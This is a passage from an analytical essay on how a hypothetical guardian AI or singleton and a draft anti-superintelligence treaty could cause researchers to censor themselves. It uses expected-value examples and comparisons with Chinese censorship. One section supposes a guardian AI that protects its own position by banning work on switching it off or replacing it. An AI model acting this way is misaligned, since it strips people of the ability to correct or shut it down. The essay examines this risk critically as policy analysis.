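Researchers also can't ask about discoveries they haven't made yet. A hospital team training a program to read X-rays, which the draft expressly permits, might find a method that would let anyone train any AI with a tenth of the computing power. The draft provides secure channels for reporting such accidental discoveries, but it would forbid the team to publish or teach the method if officials classified it as prohibited. A cautious hospital might therefore tell its staff to use existing methods and not look for better ones.

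### Blocking without punishing

The main objection to the argument is that a guardian may not need to punish anybody. The Chinese state often can't prevent an article from appearing, so it frightens people with the threat of punishment. A guardian that could prevent the act itself would not need to frighten them. Yudkowsky writes that the underlying operating system "will step in", which describes prevention rather than punishment.

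This depends on the guardian's design. In *2084*, a short story on the investor Joe Lonsdale's blog, scientists who violate a global AI's rules end up in custody, and a prominent physicist disappears. The newest celebrities seem to have no opinion of the system beyond gratitude. The story is fiction, but its guardian works like an anaconda in a chandelier, whose presence overhead is enough to make people censor themselves.

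An invented example shows how much difference it makes if the guardian only blocks. Suppose that a project will bring a gain of 1 if it goes ahead, and that the guardian has a 12.5 per cent chance of blocking it. This was also the risk on each of the writer's 40 doubtful topics. The writer kept her gain even if the state punished her, whereas a blocked project brings no gain at all. It is worth starting if:

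chance of going ahead × gain > chance of a block × loss if blocked

The left side is 0.875 × 1, or 0.875. If a block would cost 0.5 in wasted time and materials, the right side is only 0.0625, so the project goes ahead. If a block would cost 10, the right side is 1.25 and the project is not worth starting. The two sides are equal when the loss is 7. This turning point depends heavily on how uncertain people are:

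| Risk of a block | Loss at which the project stops being worth starting |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 12.5% | 7 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 1 |

A guardian that answered enough questions to cut the risk from 12.5 to 5 per cent would therefore make the project with a possible loss of 10 worth pursuing, even if the guardian couldn't promise anything.

Most laboratory research resembles the project that risks 0.5. A blocked experiment wastes some materials and a few weeks, and the scientists can start another one. They would have good reason to go right up to the limit to find out where it is. They could play edge ball without the danger, and would probably hold back much less than scholars in China do.

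Doctoral students are an exception. Suppose a student values a doubtful topic 1 point more than a safe one, and a block in her third year would lose her 10 points. If the risk of a block is 12.5 per cent, her expected loss is 1.25 points, so she should choose the safe topic even though nobody would punish her for choosing the other. A sensible supervisor would recommend the safe topic, as many supervisors in the Japanese survey did.

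Capital-intensive industries are in a similar position. Suppose a company hopes to gain 1 from a chip factory and would lose 10 if the guardian stopped it from opening. The company will build the factory only if it thinks the risk of a block is below about 9 per cent. Specialised equipment makes this worse because it is hard to reuse. If the company could recover 6 of the 10 by using the factory for other products, it would lose only 4 and would build even at a risk of 12.5 per cent.

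Under the draft treaty, a chipmaker could legally own a factory but be unable to improve it, because the ban covers advances in making AI chips. The coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could also cap annual production. Investors would have to guess at the ban's reach and at any cap, and regulators can step in late, as they did when they halted Ant Group's share sale.

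The timing of a block matters almost as much as whether a punishment follows. If the guardian stopped the forbidden factory when the company made its first small purchase, the loss might be 0.5 instead of 10, and the company could safely begin. But the guardian would then have to predict what a project would lead to, and it would wrongly stop some harmless ones. If it waited until it was certain, it would stop fewer harmless projects but ruin the companies it did stop, and their competitors would avoid anything similar. Goertzel discusses whether the Nanny could recognise a rival technology and "nip it in the bud", so he seems to favour acting early.

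Compensation could solve part of this problem. If the guardian paid back 4 of the 10 that a block cost, the remaining loss of 6 would be below the turning point. Some companies might then propose projects they expected the guardian to block, though they would still lose money unless it paid them in full. Scher and colleagues describe a related precedent, a centre established in 1994 that kept Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work. Goertzel's Nanny would also reduce losses indirectly. If it really abolished scarcity, a scientist whose project failed would keep her home and medical care, and depend much less on any employer than a Chinese lecturer does.

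The draft treaty, however, relies on punishment. It calls for penalties that would be "a sufficient deterrent", and the commentary adds that they may need to be severe. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Anyone who broke the training limits without authorisation would be presumed to be making such an attempt, so a company that exceeded 10^24 operations through bad accounting would start under that suspicion.

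Adding a penalty of 50 to the example raises the expected loss by 6.25, far more than the gain of 1. Even the scientist who risked only 0.5 in materials would then avoid the doubtful area. If people built a guardian but kept such laws, they would bring back most of the fear that its ability to block had made unnecessary.

The treaty would also burden people who complied with it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers working in areas "adjacent" to the ban, and monitor whether and where they were employed. Someone who disliked this scrutiny could avoid it by choosing a field further from the ban. A guardian that reliably blocked banned work would make such interviews less necessary, though Goertzel's would watch everybody anyway.

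### Whether a guardian would gain from fear

Link argues that the Chinese Communist Party benefits from general fear. A guardian AI meant only to prevent certain dangerous acts would gain nothing if people also avoided harmless ones. If it could prevent the dangerous acts, it would have no reason to keep its rules unclear, except where explaining them would itself be dangerous.

The exception is the guardian's own survival. Bostrom defines a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, and Goertzel's Nanny would have to prevent technologies that threatened its work. The ban could therefore cover a group that studied how to switch the Nanny off. It could also cover a group that only campaigned to replace it, if the Nanny judged that the campaign would lead to such a technology. Any guardian with a duty to protect its own position would have a reason to distrust independent groups,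 as China's rulers distrusted the qigong organisations.

Goertzel includes two safeguards against this. The Nanny would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance, and it would have to be open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it had misunderstood its goals. Both safeguards, especially the second, would work much better if people spoke freely. If the Nanny frightened its critics into silence, it would receive no suggestions and could carry on with its mistake, just as the government in Lorentzen's model loses by frightening the people who inform it.

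Goertzel acknowledges, with an "Oops," that someone might notice a fatal flaw in the scheme shortly after the Nanny takes control, when nobody can undo it.

### No rival, no exit and no divided bureaucracy

Bostrom lists several things that limit the damage when an ordinary state goes wrong. Other states may overtake it or intervene. Its people can emigrate, its neighbours' inventions gradually reach it, and its reformers can learn from more successful societies. None of these would help people under a bad singleton. Perry Link could keep writing from the United States without a Chinese visa, but scientists under a guardian would have nowhere else to take a forbidden project.

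The absence of rivals would also make mistaken limits harder to discover. If one country bans a harmless technology, another can develop it and show that nothing terrible happens, but nobody could do this if a guardian banned it everywhere. Likewise, if everyone abandoned permitted work out of caution, there would be no example to show that it was allowed. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within itself. A guardian could do something similar by encouraging a few laboratories to test doubtful areas under supervision, so that the rest could see the result.

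Competition between companies, which made Weibo delete less than it was told to, would continue under a guardian AI. A company that gave up permitted products out of caution would lose customers to one that went right up to the limit. This would push companies to be bolder with cheap projects, but less so with projects whose failure could bankrupt them, because their competitors would be just as cautious about those.

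A single guardian would presumably give everyone the same answer, which would at least spare people the mixed signals of a divided state. But division sometimes protects people, as it did the Beijing newspaper that questioned the official calm in Wuhan. Anyone the guardian treated unfairly would have no other office to turn to.

The draft treaty would not provide that consistency either. The United States and China could each veto decisions of the coalition's technical body. A researcher might get the body's approval for a project and then lose it because of a dispute between Washington and Beijing unrelated to her work.

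### Limits that others would add

Even if the guardian were clear and mild, people would still deal with governments, universities, employers and insurers. Institutions close to the guardian's limits could add restrictions of their own, as Chinese local officials kept doing with COVID rules after Beijing had told them to stop.

Suppose a university gains only 0.1 from a scientist's doubtful project, since most of the credit goes to her. If the guardian blocks the project, it also closes the university's shared computing centre for inspection, and the university loses 5. If the chance of a block is 12.5 per cent, the university expects to gain 0.0875 and lose 0.625, so it refuses permission. The scientist would have gone ahead, and the guardian would probably have allowed it. Chinese platforms are in the same position as the university when they decide whether to keep a user's post.

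The draft treaty would make institutions even more cautious. It prohibits funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing forbidden research as well as doing it. A journal editor or a charity would therefore have to judge what was forbidden, usually with less technical knowledge than the scientist. They might refuse anything that sounded like forbidden research, much as Soviet editors cut more than the censors' list required.

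Insurers could make people either bolder or more timid. Suppose a company would gain 1 from a project and lose 5 if the guardian blocked it. On average the project is worth starting, but a nervous owner might not risk it. An insurer that covered the loss for a premium of 0.7 would make the risk much easier to accept. But an insurer that couldn't estimate the risk might exclude such projects, and banks might then refuse to lend. Sheffield Hallam University's insurance trouble suggests that a university might also drop work it couldn't insure.

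A guardian could discourage some of this by treating needless refusals as a fault, much as the Chinese standard for chatbots limits how many legitimate questions they may refuse. But it would then have to supervise universities and insurers in matters that a limited guardian is supposed to leave to people.

### Research nearest the line

The draft treaty gives the best indication of which scientists would face the most doubt, because Scher and colleagues name fields on both sides of the limit. They want to permit and encourage work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials, climate models and robots for particular tasks. A chemist who used existing AI to search for a drug would have little to worry about under their rules, though perhaps more under Goertzel's Nanny, since he fears dangerous uses of synthetic biology. Several other fields would be much closer:

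| Research | Why people would be unsure |
|---|---|
| New ways of training general-purpose AI | The ban depends on whether an improvement is "significant" or "dramatic" |
| Training one AI across many separate sites | Hospitals can use it to keep patients' records in place, but it could also help people avoid inspection |
| More efficient chips, including those for home computers | Better chips save electricity and also make a secret data centre easier to hide |
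| Brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of connections between nerve cells | The draft leaves room to restrict them later if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence |
| Simulations of minds | Under the Sysop, the question would be whether the simulation could suffer |

Connectomics could become sensitive as suddenly as research on the origin of COVID-19 did. A neuroscientist who maps a mouse's brain to understand epilepsy may have no interest in AI. But if she needs a microscope that will take ten years to pay for, she has to consider the chance that officials will restrict her field in the sixth year.

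Self-censorship would be most awkward in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift their halt once alignment researchers had built up years of success, and Goertzel wants the Nanny to hold power only while people learn how to create more powerful AI safely. Both schemes therefore depend on alignment research. But a better method of making an AI follow instructions usually makes it more useful as well, so its inventor could not be sure that officials would treat it as a safety measure rather than a forbidden improvement. If alignment researchers held back as much as cautious Chinese scholars do, the halt or the Nanny's rule would last longer than its designers intended.
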